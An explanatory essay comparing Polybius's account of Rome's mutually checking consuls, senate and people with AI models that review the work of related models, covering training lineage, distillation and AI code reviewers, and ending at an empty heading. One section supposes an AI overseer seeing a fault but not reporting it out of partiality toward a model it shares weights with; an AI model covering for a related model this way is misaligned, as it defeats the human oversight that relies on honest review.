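# Polybius's mixed constitution and mutual checks among AI overseers that share a training lineage

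## What are a mixed constitution, an AI overseer and a training lineage?

A mixed constitution is a government that combines rule by one person, rule by a few and rule by the many. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, argued that Rome had stayed stable while it conquered most of the Mediterranean because its consuls, senate and people each had enough power to obstruct the other two. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now need checks too, because their models produce more work than people can inspect. They use models to inspect that work. The inspecting model often comes from the same company as the model it inspects, and sometimes the two are the same model. The comparison with Rome raises the question of whether checks like those Polybius described can hold among such closely related overseers.

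### Polybius and his sixth book

Polybius lived from about 200 to about 118 BC. His father was a leading figure in the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, and Polybius himself commanded its cavalry in 170/169, according to Nicholson's reference entry *Polybius (1)*. After Rome defeated King Perseus of Macedon at Pydna in 168, another Achaean politician denounced Polybius as insufficiently friendly to the Romans. They deported him with about a thousand other prominent Achaeans and held them in Italy without trial. Unlike most of the others, Polybius was allowed to stay in Rome, where he became friend and mentor to Scipio Aemilianus, the general who later destroyed Carthage. He spent sixteen years in Italy and began his history of Rome's rise there.

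Polybius wanted to explain how, and under what sort of constitution, the Romans came to rule nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years, from 220 to 167 BC. Book 6, on the constitution, interrupts the story just after Cannae, the battle of 216 BC in which Hannibal brought Rome close to collapse. Polybius chose this point deliberately. In *The Histories* (1923 translation), he argues that a state, like a man, should be judged by how it bears extreme changes of fortune. He also calls the form of its constitution the chief cause of a state's success or failure in all matters.

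Only the first five of Polybius's forty books survive whole. For Book 6, scholars rely on two sets of medieval excerpts and quotations in later authors. Walbank (1998), in *A Greek Looks at Rome*, thinks they can still reconstruct the book's shape with some confidence. The passage on the powers of the consuls, senate and people is complete, but the account of how Rome's constitution developed, down to about 450 BC, is almost entirely lost. Walbank also warns that Polybius interpreted Roman institutions through older Greek theory and sometimes simplified the evidence to fit.

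### Six constitutions, and how each one decays

Greek theorists before Polybius commonly recognised three constitutions: kingship, aristocracy and democracy. Polybius objects that each has a corrupt counterpart that resembles it on the surface, so there are six.

| Who rules | Good form | What makes it good | Corrupt form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Subjects accept the king willingly, and he governs by reason more than by fear | Tyranny |
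| A few | Aristocracy | The rulers are a select body of the most just and wise | Oligarchy |
| The many | Democracy | The majority decides, among citizens who honour gods, parents, elders and laws | Mob rule |

The six forms follow one another in a fixed order. Polybius starts from a catastrophe, such as a flood or famine, after which the survivors band together and the strongest man leads them. He calls this primitive stage monarchy. It becomes kingship once people have formed some notion of justice and obey the ruler because they approve of his judgements. They then keep his descendants in office, expecting that men fathered and raised by such a king will share his principles. But the heirs find safety and plenty already provided, give way to their appetites, and turn kingship into tyranny.

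The noblest citizens conspire against the tyrant, and the grateful people hand them the government. This aristocracy lasts until their sons inherit it. The sons have never known misfortune or lived as the equals of other citizens. They turn to greed and debauchery, and the aristocracy becomes an oligarchy. The people kill or banish them too. Having suffered under a king and then a select few, the people trust only themselves and set up a democracy. By the time of the founders' grandchildren, people are so used to equality and free speech that they no longer value them. Rich men who want power bribe the crowd, the crowd learns to live on gifts, and a bold leader without money organises it for plunder. Violence continues until the people find a master again and the cycle starts over.

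The cycle is thin as history. Walbank points out that its last turn draws on the Greek tyrants of Polybius's own era and bears no relation to Rome. He also doubts that anyone has reconciled the cycle with Polybius's claim that states, like living things, have a birth, a prime and a death, since a circle has no prime. But Polybius is consistent about the cause of decay, which is the part of the theory that matters for the idea of checks. He argues that every simple constitution has a vice bred into it, just as iron has rust and timber has woodworm, which destroy them even when nothing from outside does them harm. The vice of kingship is despotism, that of aristocracy is oligarchy, and that of democracy is the savage rule of violence. Defending the state against foreign enemies does nothing about these vices, and on Walbank's reading Polybius never suggests that moral pressure on the rulers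 could correct them.

Polybius's remedy is to combine the forms. He credits the idea to Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, who foresaw the decay and divided power among kings, elders and commons. Each would counteract the force of the others and keep the state level "like a well-trimmed boat". The kings avoided arrogance because they feared the commons, who dared not treat the kings with contempt because they feared the elders. Rome reached the same arrangement without a lawgiver, by learning from its disasters through a long series of struggles.

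The word "mixing" can mislead, because Greek writers used it for several different things. *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* (Lane, 2026) separates three of them. A constitution may blend its ingredients until nobody can tell them apart. It may keep elements of oligarchy and democracy, for example, side by side with little effect on each other. Or its parts may counterbalance one another, each able to correct the others when they start to go wrong, which is what Polybius means. Walbank makes the same point about Rome, whose three powers stayed separate and restrained one another. Polybius's remedy also depends on the parts having different vices. A king may be tempted by despotism, but the commons, who would suffer under it, are not, so they have reason to resist.

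Walbank describes the mixed constitution as a brake on the cycle. Polybius did not think it cured the vice for good, and he expected Rome to decline too.

### How developers make a language model, and what an AI overseer does

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, that produces text. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred experts wrote, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text and other material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns general patterns of language and fact, and the result is called a base model.

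Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The rewards can be based on human ratings or, in fields such as mathematics and coding, on an automatic check. Because post-training takes much less computing power than pre-training, developers can make many finished models from one base model.

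Developers sometimes use distillation, in which they train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model by training it on the teacher's outputs. Some researchers have made highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

An AI overseer is a model that judges, monitors or audits the output or actions of another model. Some overseers grade answers. Others follow what an AI agent does on a computer, or read the reasoning it writes as it works. The most ordinary case is code review, in which programmers traditionally read each other's proposed changes to shared software before the changes go in. AI models now do much of this reading. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the system at OpenAI, where an AI reviewer examines every proposed change. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes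 a day from outside the company. AI wrote many of these changes. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of its comments led to a correction.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of what such a reviewer can catch. Someone proposed a one-line change to a live service, the kind that usually gets quick approval. The AI reviewers flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step at which the service verifies who is logging in. The engineer fixed the problem and said they would not have caught it alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, this type of overseer labels its findings by severity but neither approves nor blocks the change, leaving that decision to a person.

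### Training lineage by degrees

A model's training lineage consists of its base model, its training data, any other models used to train it and the developer's training methods. Two models can share nearly all of their lineage or very little of it.

Two AI systems are most closely related when they are copies of the same weights, doing different jobs under different instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report an example from OpenAI, where the system that writes the code and the system that reviews it are "the same underlying model".

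Different models that developers have fine-tuned from one base model are a step further apart. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, represent these models as a family tree with the base model at the root. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and alters them, so a child begins as a copy of its parent, including its weaknesses. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent are siblings. Some developers also merge the weights of two models into one, and this kind of tree can't represent a model with two parents.

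A model family is a looser unit than a lineage, the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Its members usually share much of their lineage, but the name doesn't show how much. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates how closely two models are related by asking them about obscure facts and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. The test distinguishes models that share weights, models that differ in their later training, and models retrained from scratch. Li applies it to successive versions within the families of companies that keep their weights private. A new version number may therefore mean fresh post-training on an old base or a new network. Distillation, which trains one model on another's predictions, can also link members of a family. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites two documented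 examples. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1 models and then distilling into them, and Google trained two of its Gemma 2 models on the predictions of a larger teacher.

Models from different families of the same developer may share no weights, but they can still share the company's data, its training methods and its staff's idea of a good answer. The remaining link between models from different developers is overlapping data. The leading training sets draw on material from across the internet, so competing companies are bound to train on many of the same pages.

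These degrees do not form a strict order, because a model from one company can be distilled from another company's model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines two models that started from Alibaba's Qwen base models and were then trained on the outputs of R1, a reasoning model from Alibaba's competitor DeepSeek. Twelve further models descend from those two. The paper also covers a model trained partly on answers from both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. An overseer and the model it checks can therefore come from different companies and still have been trained on the same model's outputs.

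An outsider may have trouble finding out a model's training lineage. Ogawa and colleagues note that on model-sharing platforms, publishers choose whether to state which base model they used, and nobody verifies what they state. Their method infers a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. It named the right parent 74% of the time, compared with at most one time in six for guessing. However, that result required the same examples that the developers had used to fine-tune the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how companies develop the most advanced commercial systems is limited.

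### Not seeing a fault, and not acting on it

An overseer can let a fault through because it does not see the fault, or because it sees the fault and does not act. The reviewer may read the line that breaks authentication without its analysis marking the line as wrong, or its analysis may mark the line and the reviewer may still not report it. The programmer receives a clean review either way and cannot tell which happened.

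Failing to act need not involve any favouritism. OpenAI's reviewer holds some findings back by design, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues put the trade-off as a sum that each reported finding should make as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Here P stands for probability. A suspicion that is probably right can still get a negative value if the bug is trivial and checking it would take an engineer an hour. The reviewer then doesn't report what it found. An overseer may also stay silent for a less innocent reason, partiality, which means treating a model more leniently because of a tie to it, for instance because the two are copies of one model.

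A Roman magistrate could fail in the same two ways, by not knowing about a colleague's abuse or by knowing and staying silent. For AI overseers that share a training lineage, the question is how often each failure occurs and whether several overseers fail that way on the same case.

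## How do Polybius's three powers restrain one another?

In chapters 11 to 18 of Book 6, Polybius describes the Roman constitution as he thought it stood during the war with Hannibal. Chapters 12 to 14 list what the consuls, the senate and the people each control, and chapters 15 to 17 list what each needs from the others. Nearly all the checks come from these needs. A general, for example, had reason to fear others in Rome mainly because they supplied his army, confirmed his treaties and judged his conduct.

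### What each power controls

A visitor's idea of the Roman constitution depended on which part of the government he looked at. The two consuls, whom the people elected for a year, resembled kings. In the city they commanded every other magistrate except the tribunes, whom the common people elected as their protectors. They brought foreign envoys and urgent business before the senate, carried out its decrees, summoned the popular assemblies and put proposals to them. In war their power was almost unlimited. They levied soldiers, told the allies what to contribute, appointed officers, punished anyone under their command and spent what they liked from public funds. A quaestor, or treasury official, went with them to carry out their instructions.

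Someone who stayed in Rome while the consuls were away would have called Rome's government an aristocracy. The senate, whose members had held high office and then sat for life, controlled revenue and spending. The quaestors needed its decree for every payment except those to the consuls. It also authorized spending on the largest item, the public works that magistrates called censors commissioned every five years. It investigated treason, conspiracy, poisoning and assassination throughout Italy. It also dealt with foreign embassies, so many Greek states and kings were convinced that Rome was an aristocracy.

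The people alone could confer honours and inflict punishment, which Polybius thinks are the only things that hold human society together. They elected the magistrates, passed or rejected laws, decided on war and peace, and ratified treaties. Only they could try a citizen on a capital charge. They also heard many of the cases in which a former holder of the highest office faced a fine.

### What each power needs from the others

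| Who holds the check | Over the consuls | Over the senate | Over the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consuls | – | Polybius names none | Authority over every citizen serving in the field |
| Senate | Grain, clothing and pay; a longer command; consent and money for a triumph | – | Relief for public contractors; the judges in most large civil suits |
| People | Ratification of treaties; judgement of their conduct after office | Confirmation of capital inquiries; laws on its powers, rank and property; a tribune's veto | – |

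A consul usually marched out with two legions, which on the figures Polybius gives later in Book 6 meant 8,400 infantry and 600 cavalry, besides the allied troops. A foot soldier received about two-thirds of a medimnus of grain a month, or roughly 35 litres, so the Roman infantry alone needed some 290,000 litres a month. Pay for the two legions came to roughly 3,400 drachmas a day, before deductions for food and clothing. The consul can order these men into battle and punish the ones who run away, but he can't supply their grain himself. If the senate chooses to be "deliberately negligent and obstructive", it can stop the campaign by doing nothing, without countermanding an order or dismissing anybody.

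Polybius does not explain how the senate's control over the army's pay fits with his earlier statement that a consul may spend as much public money as he chooses. Perhaps a consul drew money freely when he set out but depended on the senate for whatever had to be sent to him later.

Even if the supplies arrive, the consul's year may end before the war does. The senate then decides whether he stays in command or hands over to a successor. If he wins, he will want a triumph, the procession in which a general displayed his achievements to his fellow citizens. He can't hold a proper one, and sometimes can't hold one at all, unless the senate agrees and pays for it. The people can annul the peace terms he has negotiated, and he must account to them for his actions when he leaves office.

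None of this lets the senators command the army. They can make the consul fail only by withholding supplies and letting Roman soldiers go hungry, possibly in front of an enemy. Because using this power would harm Rome itself, much of its value must have come from the consul's knowing that the senate had it.

The senate in turn has to respect the wishes of the people. It cannot carry through an inquiry into an offence punishable by death unless the people confirm its decree. If someone proposes a law to take away the senate's traditional authority, abolish the senators' privileges or reduce their private fortunes, the people alone decide whether it passes. Polybius regards the tribunes' power as the most important check on the senate: if a single tribune intervenes, the senate cannot make any final decision or even meet.

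A tribune who notices an abuse can halt it alone, without a majority even among his fellow tribunes. Unlike the senate's hold over grain, his power does not depend on supplying something that the other side could go without for a while or obtain elsewhere. But he can also halt the state's business for a bad reason. Polybius answers only that the tribunes are always obliged to do what the people decree and to attend to their wishes. He does not say what happens when a tribune ignores the people, or when the senators win a tribune over.

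Polybius also names no check by the consuls on the senate. Walbank writes that Polybius shows how any two of the powers can constrain the third. That is true of the checks on the consuls and the people, but chapter 16 describes only what the people can do to the senate. Chapter 12 can fill this gap, because the senate relies on the consuls to bring it urgent business and carry out its decrees. *Republican Virtues* (2025), an article on the moral side of Book 6, reads the passage this way. The reading is reasonable, but Polybius himself does not call the consuls' role a check.

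The people depend on the senate as individuals. The censors let out contracts for building and repairing public works, and for the use of rivers, harbours, mines and public land. Polybius claims that almost everyone had a stake in these contracts, whether by buying them, joining as partners, standing surety or pledging their own property. The senate could give a contractor more time, ease his terms after an accident or release him if the work proved impossible. Senators also served as judges in most civil trials where large interests were at stake. A citizen who might one day need such a favour would hesitate to oppose the senate. He would be just as reluctant to oppose the consuls, since he might have to serve under one.

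Polybius's account of what restrains the people is the weakest of the three. Walbank, in *Polybius and the Roman State* (1964), points out that Polybius here identifies "the people" with the group that soon afterwards emerged as the *equites*, the wealthy class below the senators. But citizens in general vote on laws and elect consuls. If Polybius exaggerated how many people were involved in public contracts, a poor voter with no contract and no lawsuit had much less reason to fear the senate than he suggests.

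### What the mechanism rests on

Most of these checks work because the three powers control different resources. If Rome had divided its government among three senates, each with its own treasury and army, none could have cut off another's grain. They could have fought or agreed to leave one another alone, but they could not have obstructed one another in the way Polybius describes. A difference between two powers allows restraint only when one holds something the other lacks, as the senate holds the supplies a general's army needs.

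The need must also be mutual. John Adams, the American statesman, rejected this part of the theory in 1787. In the passage that Lane quotes, he argued that three orders can balance each other only if each is "independent and absolute" in its own department, which would require a veto for each. Polybius holds almost the opposite view, that the arrangement is stable because none of the three is absolute, so the others can thwart whatever it intends. Adams has a point, since a body that depends on another for its money can be bullied as well as restrained. Polybius can reply that in Rome the bully would need something too, but that reply works only where the dependence is mutual. It is least convincing for the consuls and the senate, because he lists three things that the senate can withhold and nothing that the consuls can.

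In ordinary times the powers restrain one another mostly through fear. Polybius writes that each dreads interference by the others from the outset, so an aggressive move seldom gets far. *Republican Virtues* lists the Greek verbs he uses for what the powers do to each other, including those for counteracting, disabling, entangling and hindering. Nobody has to be public-spirited for this to work, since a consul can behave well purely because he expects trouble if he doesn't. Chaipumee, in *The Roman Republic as Polybius’ and Cicero’s Model for the Mixed Regime*, describes the result as a reciprocal benefit, which falls short of the common good but isn't the private advantage of one power either.

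Fear of obstruction restrains a power only if the others are willing to obstruct it. Polybius introduces the checks as things that each power can do "if they wish", and he gives no reason why a consul and a group of senators should not agree to leave each other alone. He also says little about how one power finds out what another is doing. The quaestor who travels with the consul carries out the consul's instructions, and Polybius does not describe him as an auditor. Polybius worries about one power openly outgrowing the other two, which would be hard to miss. But if a consul quietly stole from his allies, the people might never hear of it unless the account he gave on leaving office exposed him.

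Finally, the powers must be able to stop obstructing one another. Thomas Hobbes thought that a mixed government was no government, only a commonwealth divided into three factions. As Lane explains, he saw it as likely to cause the civil war it was supposed to prevent. Polybius relies on foreign danger to unite the three powers. When an enemy threatens, he writes, they support each other, compete to find ways to meet the need, and carry out every decision promptly. Once the danger has passed, success makes people idle and overbearing, and the checks then take effect.

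Walbank thinks this passage reads very much like a reply to Scipio Nasica. Before Rome's last war with Carthage, Nasica argued that the Romans should leave Carthage standing, because without an enemy to fear they would turn on one another. Polybius believed the constitution could keep the peace at home by itself. But he offers no rule for breaking a deadlock in peacetime, when no enemy forces an agreement, so Hobbes's objection is only partly answered.

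In chapters 15 to 17, Polybius describes what the three powers were able to do, but he names no consul whom the senate denied supplies and no tribune who closed a senate sitting. We need other evidence to tell whether Rome really worked this way.

### Polybius against Plato and Aristotle

Lane distinguishes three kinds of mixing: blending; passive counterbalancing, in which the elements merely sit side by side; and active counterbalancing, which is Polybius's kind. She compares active counterbalancing to a pendulum with several weights, where one weight knocks back another that swings out of its orbit.

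Plato comes closest to blending. In the *Laws* he recommends a constitution that combines monarchy and democracy without taking either to an extreme, and he describes Sparta as such a mixture. In the *Republic* he had treated Sparta as a simple constitution, devoted to honour and secretly corrupted by greed. Aristotle mostly had passive counterbalancing in mind. For example, he describes laws that fine the rich for one thing and the poor for another, which gives both groups a reason to take part in public life. The oligarchic law and the democratic law both remain in force, but neither restrains the other.

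Aristotle also described a "middle" constitution, which he refused to call mixed, in which most citizens and office-holders are neither rich nor poor. As Lane reads him, it succeeds because its citizens resemble one another and so have less to fight about. Polybius instead expects stability to come from the different powers that the consuls, senate and people hold, and he needs those differences to last. A state of similar citizens might well be peaceful on Aristotle's account, but nobody in it would be in a position to restrain an ambitious general as the senate does.

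Aristotle and Polybius nevertheless use much the same test for a successful mixed constitution. For Aristotle, democracy and oligarchy are well mixed when people can call the result by either name. Polybius writes that not even a native could say for certain whether Rome was an aristocracy, a democracy or a monarchy. Passive counterbalancing could give the same impression, so the test cannot show that the parts of a constitution are restraining one another.

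Polybius may not have invented active counterbalancing. Lane points to *On Law and Justice*, a treatise attributed to the philosopher Archytas but probably written by a later author. According to the treatise, when some of Sparta's rulers take more than their fair share, others hold them back. Sparta is also Polybius's first example. He describes Lycurgus's design as one in which the elders support the kings, the weaker side. In the version by Plutarch, a biographer who wrote several centuries later, the elders sided with the kings to curb democracy and with the people to resist tyranny.

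In chapter 10, Polybius names no check on the elders in Lycurgus's design. He says only that, as men selected from the best citizens, they could be relied on to take the side of justice. One of the design's three parts therefore depends on the good character of its members. According to Plutarch, as Lane reports, the oligarchic element proved too dominant, and Lycurgus's successors added five powerful elected officers, the ephors, to curb it. In Polybius's account of Rome, by contrast, a single tribune can stop the senate's proceedings.

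Chaipumee puts Plato and Aristotle in one tradition, which seeks harmony between social groups, and Polybius in another, which tries to manage their conflicts. The Roman statesman Cicero, writing about the same republic a century after Polybius, chose harmony. Walbank explains that in Cicero's version the leading citizens guide the elements of the state into agreement, and the elements do not check one another. Chaipumee argues that a workable mixed constitution needs both institutions that can handle self-interest and some actual concord between the groups. In the rest of Book 6, Polybius credits Rome's success to much more than its checks, which suggests that he would have accepted a good part of this argument.

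### What checks cannot do

Polybius writes in chapter 47 that a state's customs and laws decide whether it is good or bad. Good ones make private lives orderly and the state as a whole just. He dismisses the constitution of Crete because hardly anyone could match the Cretans for treachery in private or injustice in public. He also refuses to consider Plato's ideal republic in the comparison until somebody has shown it working. He thinks comparing it with Rome or Sparta would be like comparing a statue with living men.

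*Republican Virtues* proposes that Rome's political institutions suppressed vices, while the army, the family and public ceremony trained people in virtue. Polybius's best example is the funeral of a famous man. The family chose men who resembled its ancestors to wear the ancestors' masks and robes of office. These men rode in chariots to the forum and sat in a row on ivory chairs while a speaker recounted what each ancestor had achieved. Polybius thought that young men who watched this would endure anything to earn the same glory.

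Polybius makes his strongest claim for custom when he compares how Greeks and Romans handled public money. He complains that a Greek official entrusted with a single talent cannot keep faith even when there are "ten copyists and as many seals and twice as many witnesses". By his own figures for army pay, a talent would have paid a consul's two legions for less than two days. Roman magistrates and envoys, he says, handled far larger sums honestly because they had sworn an oath. He attributes this to religion. He believes Rome's leaders deliberately filled public and private life with fear of the gods to control the common people, though a state of wise men might not have needed it.

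Polybius does not explain why twenty witnesses cannot keep one official honest. Most likely, the witnesses came from the same society as the official and shared his relaxed view of public money. If so, twenty more would hardly have helped. Copyists and seals are good for establishing what happened to the money, but someone still has to care that it is missing.

The contrast is probably too neat, because Roman oaths had punishment behind them as well as piety. After Cannae, Hannibal let ten prisoners go to Rome to ask for ransom after they swore to return. One of them went back into the camp as he was leaving, pretending he had forgotten something, and later claimed that this had fulfilled his promise. The Romans put him in irons and sent him back to Hannibal. Polybius also mentions that Rome punished bribery at elections with death, whereas candidates at Carthage bribed openly. He can't show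 how much of Roman honesty came from the oath and how much from fear of the penalty. Walbank notes that in a later book Polybius admits that the Romans of his own day no longer always resisted bribes, and dates the change to when they began their wars overseas.

Descent from good rulers doesn't guarantee good rule either. At each turn of Polybius's cycle of constitutions, the heirs of good rulers inherit their position and upbringing, but not the experience of hardship that taught the founders restraint. Roman funerals seem to be an attempt to make up for that missing experience through ceremony, although Polybius doesn't make this connection himself.

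Carthage shows that a state can have all three powers and still decline. It had kings, a council of elders and a people with authority in its own sphere, and Polybius thinks it was originally well designed and much like Rome. By the time of Hannibal's war, however, the masses at Carthage had gained the most say in policy, while at Rome the senate still had it. He attributes the difference to age, since Carthage had risen earlier and was already past its prime. He never says which of Carthage's checks had failed, or how.

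*Republican Virtues* doubts that the Carthaginian mob could have been behind the war, since its chief instigator, Hannibal, had been away from the city's politics for decades. It also questions whether Rome was really balanced if the senate led deliberation. On Walbank's reading, deliberation properly belongs to the aristocratic part of a mixed constitution at its best, so Polybius is consistent. But this also means that his balance never required the three powers to have equal influence, which makes it harder to say when a state has lost its balance.

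Polybius expected Rome to decline as well. In chapter 57 he predicts that a state without rivals will grow extravagant after long prosperity, and that its citizens will compete too fiercely for office. The people, resenting the greedy and flattered by the ambitious, will refuse to obey their leaders or even to be their equals, and will demand the largest share of everything. The state will then call itself free and democratic but will in fact be under mob rule.

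This is awkward for the theory, because in chapter 18 he had praised the checks for curing the insolence that prosperity brings. Walbank observes that Polybius glosses over how a mixed constitution slips back into the cycle. Polybius's own list of checks suggests one route. The people can annul a consul's treaties and put him on trial, so he has to keep their favour. This restrains him, but it also gives anyone who wants to be consul a motive to flatter them. Once the men who ought to resist the people's demands are competing for their support, hardly anyone is left to check the people, even though the people can still check the consuls.

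## Did the checks hold in Rome, and what happens when office-holders belong to one group?

Polybius treats the consuls and the senate as separate powers, but the same men served in both. A consul had normally sat in the senate for years before his election, and he kept his seat afterward. If these men also came from a small group of families, they may have had little wish to use the checks Polybius lists.

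### Who held the offices

A Roman who wanted a political career stood for the quaestorship at about 30, and winning it normally gave him a seat in the senate for life. He could hope for the consulship at about 40. Moses Finley, writing in the London Review of Books in 1983, called the result an odd kind of aristocracy. It had no hereditary titles, and its members spent fortunes competing for ordinary citizens' votes to win one-year posts. But only nobles, or outsiders whom nobles sponsored, could compete.

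Finley was reviewing *Death and Renewal*, in which Keith Hopkins and Graham Burton traced the ancestry of 364 consuls between 249 and 50 BC. According to Matsusaka (2025), in *The democratic institutions of the Roman Republic*, they found that 65% had a consul among their ancestors in the previous three generations and 35% had none. About 40% were sons of consuls. Hopkins and Burton concluded that the consuls were not an exclusive hereditary clique.

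In *The Consuls, 179-49 BC*, Badian (1990) counted each man only at his first consulship and also looked for more distant consular ancestors. The table gives the five of his periods in which most men became consul for the first time, and it includes descent he thought only probable.

| Period | First-time consuls | Son or grandson of a consul | More distant consular descent | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
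| 172–152 BC | 37 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 151–108 BC | 89 | 62 | 13 | 14 |
| 98–87 BC | 25 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| 78–70 BC | 18 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 69–49 BC | 42 | 22 | 14 | 6 |

Men of consular descent took more than 70% of the places in each of these periods. Badian adds that nobody could tell from the list that the Gracchi, the reforming tribunes of 133 and 123–122 BC, had ever held office.

The newcomers are weaker evidence of an open system than they look, because new family names might appear among the consuls from time to time even if a few dozen families monopolised the office. Finley points out that about a third of Roman men alive at 20 probably died before they were 40, so old families kept running out of candidates and needed replacing. The replacements needed noble patrons, and presumably owed them something afterwards. The records also omit advantages that a man inherited through his mother.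 A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2007) has a similar doubt about a later study, which found a significant share of new men throughout the middle Republic.

No comparable figures exist for the tribunes, because statistical evidence survives only for the two highest offices. Tribunes had to be plebeians, but by Polybius's time a plebeian could be rich and well connected. From 342 BC the Romans reserved at least one of the two consulships for a plebeian, and in 172 BC plebeians held both. Marcus Crassus, the richest man of the late Republic, was a plebeian. A tribune could therefore be a consul's son and hope to become consul himself, which would give him good reason not to offend the senators whose support he would need.

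The voters helped keep the consulship in these families. They elected consuls in an assembly of 193 voting groups, each with a single vote. The cavalry and the wealthiest class of infantry made up 88 of these groups, nine short of a majority. A famous name also helped candidates a great deal. *Death and Renewal* quotes a speech in which Cicero told an opponent, Piso, that he had crept into office on the recommendation of his smoke-blackened family busts, and that the people had voted for his family name rather than for him.

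### Aristocracy, mixed constitution or democracy?

Early in the twentieth century the historian Matthias Gelzer argued that a few noble families ran Rome through their clients, humbler citizens who owed them political support in return for protection. On this view the assemblies ratified what the nobles had already settled. Ronald Syme, the best-known historian of this school in English, thought that in every form of government "an oligarchy lurks behind the façade". In *Oligarchy at Rome* he asks who selected the candidates, decided what the people would vote on and told the consuls what to do. He answers that the senate had the advantage because its members sat for life, and that the noble families dominated it.

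Claude Nicolet went further and argued that Polybius himself regarded Rome as an aristocracy with some characteristics of the other forms. He cites a passage in Book 23 where Polybius says that Scipio Africanus pursued fame in an aristocratic state. Walbank replies that Polybius wanted a contrast with the Greek leader Philopoemen, who died in the same year and had pursued fame in a democratic one. Nicolet's other main argument depends on translating the Greek word *idiōmata* as "characteristics" where Polybius says that the best constitution combines the three *idiōmata* he has just mentioned. But Polybius had mentioned only constitutions, and Walbank thinks he changed the word to avoid repeating himself. Walbank also asks why Polybius would take such trouble to explain how a mixed constitution prevents decay if Rome did not have one.

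Walbank makes the stronger case in this exchange, but it concerns what Polybius believed. Walbank had already conceded a good deal to the other side about what Rome was really like. In his 1964 lecture, he wrote that Polybius neglects the web of political ties that kept the nobles dominant, and he called the mixed constitution an "ingenious fiction".

From the 1980s Fergus Millar argued that the people had real power. Hölkeskamp (2000) sets out his case in *The Roman Republic*. The people elected the holders of more than fifty offices every year, and only they could pass laws, which could be on any subject. Politicians had to defend their proposals in the open air before a crowd that might turn on them. Millar concluded that Rome was a direct democracy of a sort. Arena reports in *The Roman Democracy of Fergus Millar* that Millar said he first conceived this work against the background of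 the Thatcher government's reforms, though that does not weaken his evidence. Matsusaka quotes Andrew Lintott, who wrote on democracy in the middle Republic in 1987, as saying that the senate's powers rested mostly on tradition and hardly at all on written law.

Matsusaka lists cases in which the people or a magistrate ignored the senators' wishes. In 218 BC the people barred senators from owning seagoing ships large enough for trade. In 143 BC the consul Appius Claudius Pulcher celebrated a triumph although the senate had refused him one. Polybius suggests this should hardly have been possible. Cicero writes that a hostile tribune tried to pull Claudius from his chariot, but Claudius's daughter, a Vestal Virgin, held on to her father and prevented it. The family tie thus let Claudius celebrate his triumph against the opposition of both the tribune and the senate.

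Matsusaka also reports a study of praetors, the magistrates below the consuls, who received their postings by lot. Those serving in the city during a flood later reached high office more often than colleagues posted elsewhere. If nobles had fixed the elections beforehand, a flood should have made no difference.

Hölkeskamp objects that Millar concentrates on formal rights and neglects the informal hierarchies that shaped how people used them. This seems right, and assembly procedure supports it. Only the presiding officer could introduce a law, nobody could amend it from the floor, and ordinary citizens could not speak at the meeting that voted. The people could reject what a noble put before them, or support one noble against the rest, but they could not begin a prosecution themselves. They had real power, but it depended on disagreement among the nobles.

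### A veto overridden in 133 BC

The nobles did disagree. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to enforce an old limit on how much public land one man could occupy and to distribute the surplus to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Tiberius's father had been consul twice, and Octavius probably came from the family that had produced a consul in 165 BC. Plutarch, in his life of Tiberius, calls them friends and says that Octavius held back out of regard for Tiberius until a number of powerful men begged him to act. Octavius occupied a good deal of public land himself, and Tiberius offered to compensate him for it with his own money.

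Octavius refused, so Tiberius asked the people to remove him from office. The assembly voted by tribe, with 35 tribes in all. According to Plutarch, when 17 had voted for removal, Tiberius stopped the proceedings and pleaded with Octavius to give way, but he refused again. The next tribe made a majority, and one of Tiberius's freedmen dragged Octavius from the platform. The land bill passed, and Tiberius had one of his own clients elected to replace Octavius.

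Octavius and Tiberius both belonged to the nobility, but Octavius still used his veto. His membership may even have encouraged him, since he shared an interest with the landholders who pressed him to act. The veto failed because a majority could remove him from office. Tiberius defended the removal by arguing that a tribune is sacred because he serves the people, and loses this protection if he harms them. Polybius offers support for this argument, writing that tribunes must always do what the people decree. But on that principle a veto protects nobody against a majority, and a tribune who uses one can expect to be replaced by a friend of his opponent.

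The senators then used their control of money, much as Polybius says they could. They refused Tiberius the usual tent for his work on the land commission and allowed him nine obols a day for expenses. When King Attalus of Pergamum died and left his kingdom to Rome, Tiberius proposed that the people give the king's treasure to the new settlers, which would have bypassed the senate's control of finance. When Tiberius broke with custom by standing for a second year as tribune, Scipio Nasica called on the consul to stop him by force. The consul refused to kill a citizen without trial. Nasica then led a crowd of senators and their followers to the assembly, where they clubbed Tiberius and more than 300 others to death. Nasica was Tiberius's cousin, and the historian Velleius Paterculus praises him for putting his country before his family.

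Each side in this quarrel had a check on the other and a way around the other's check, but Rome had no accepted way to end the quarrel.

### The pact of 59 BC

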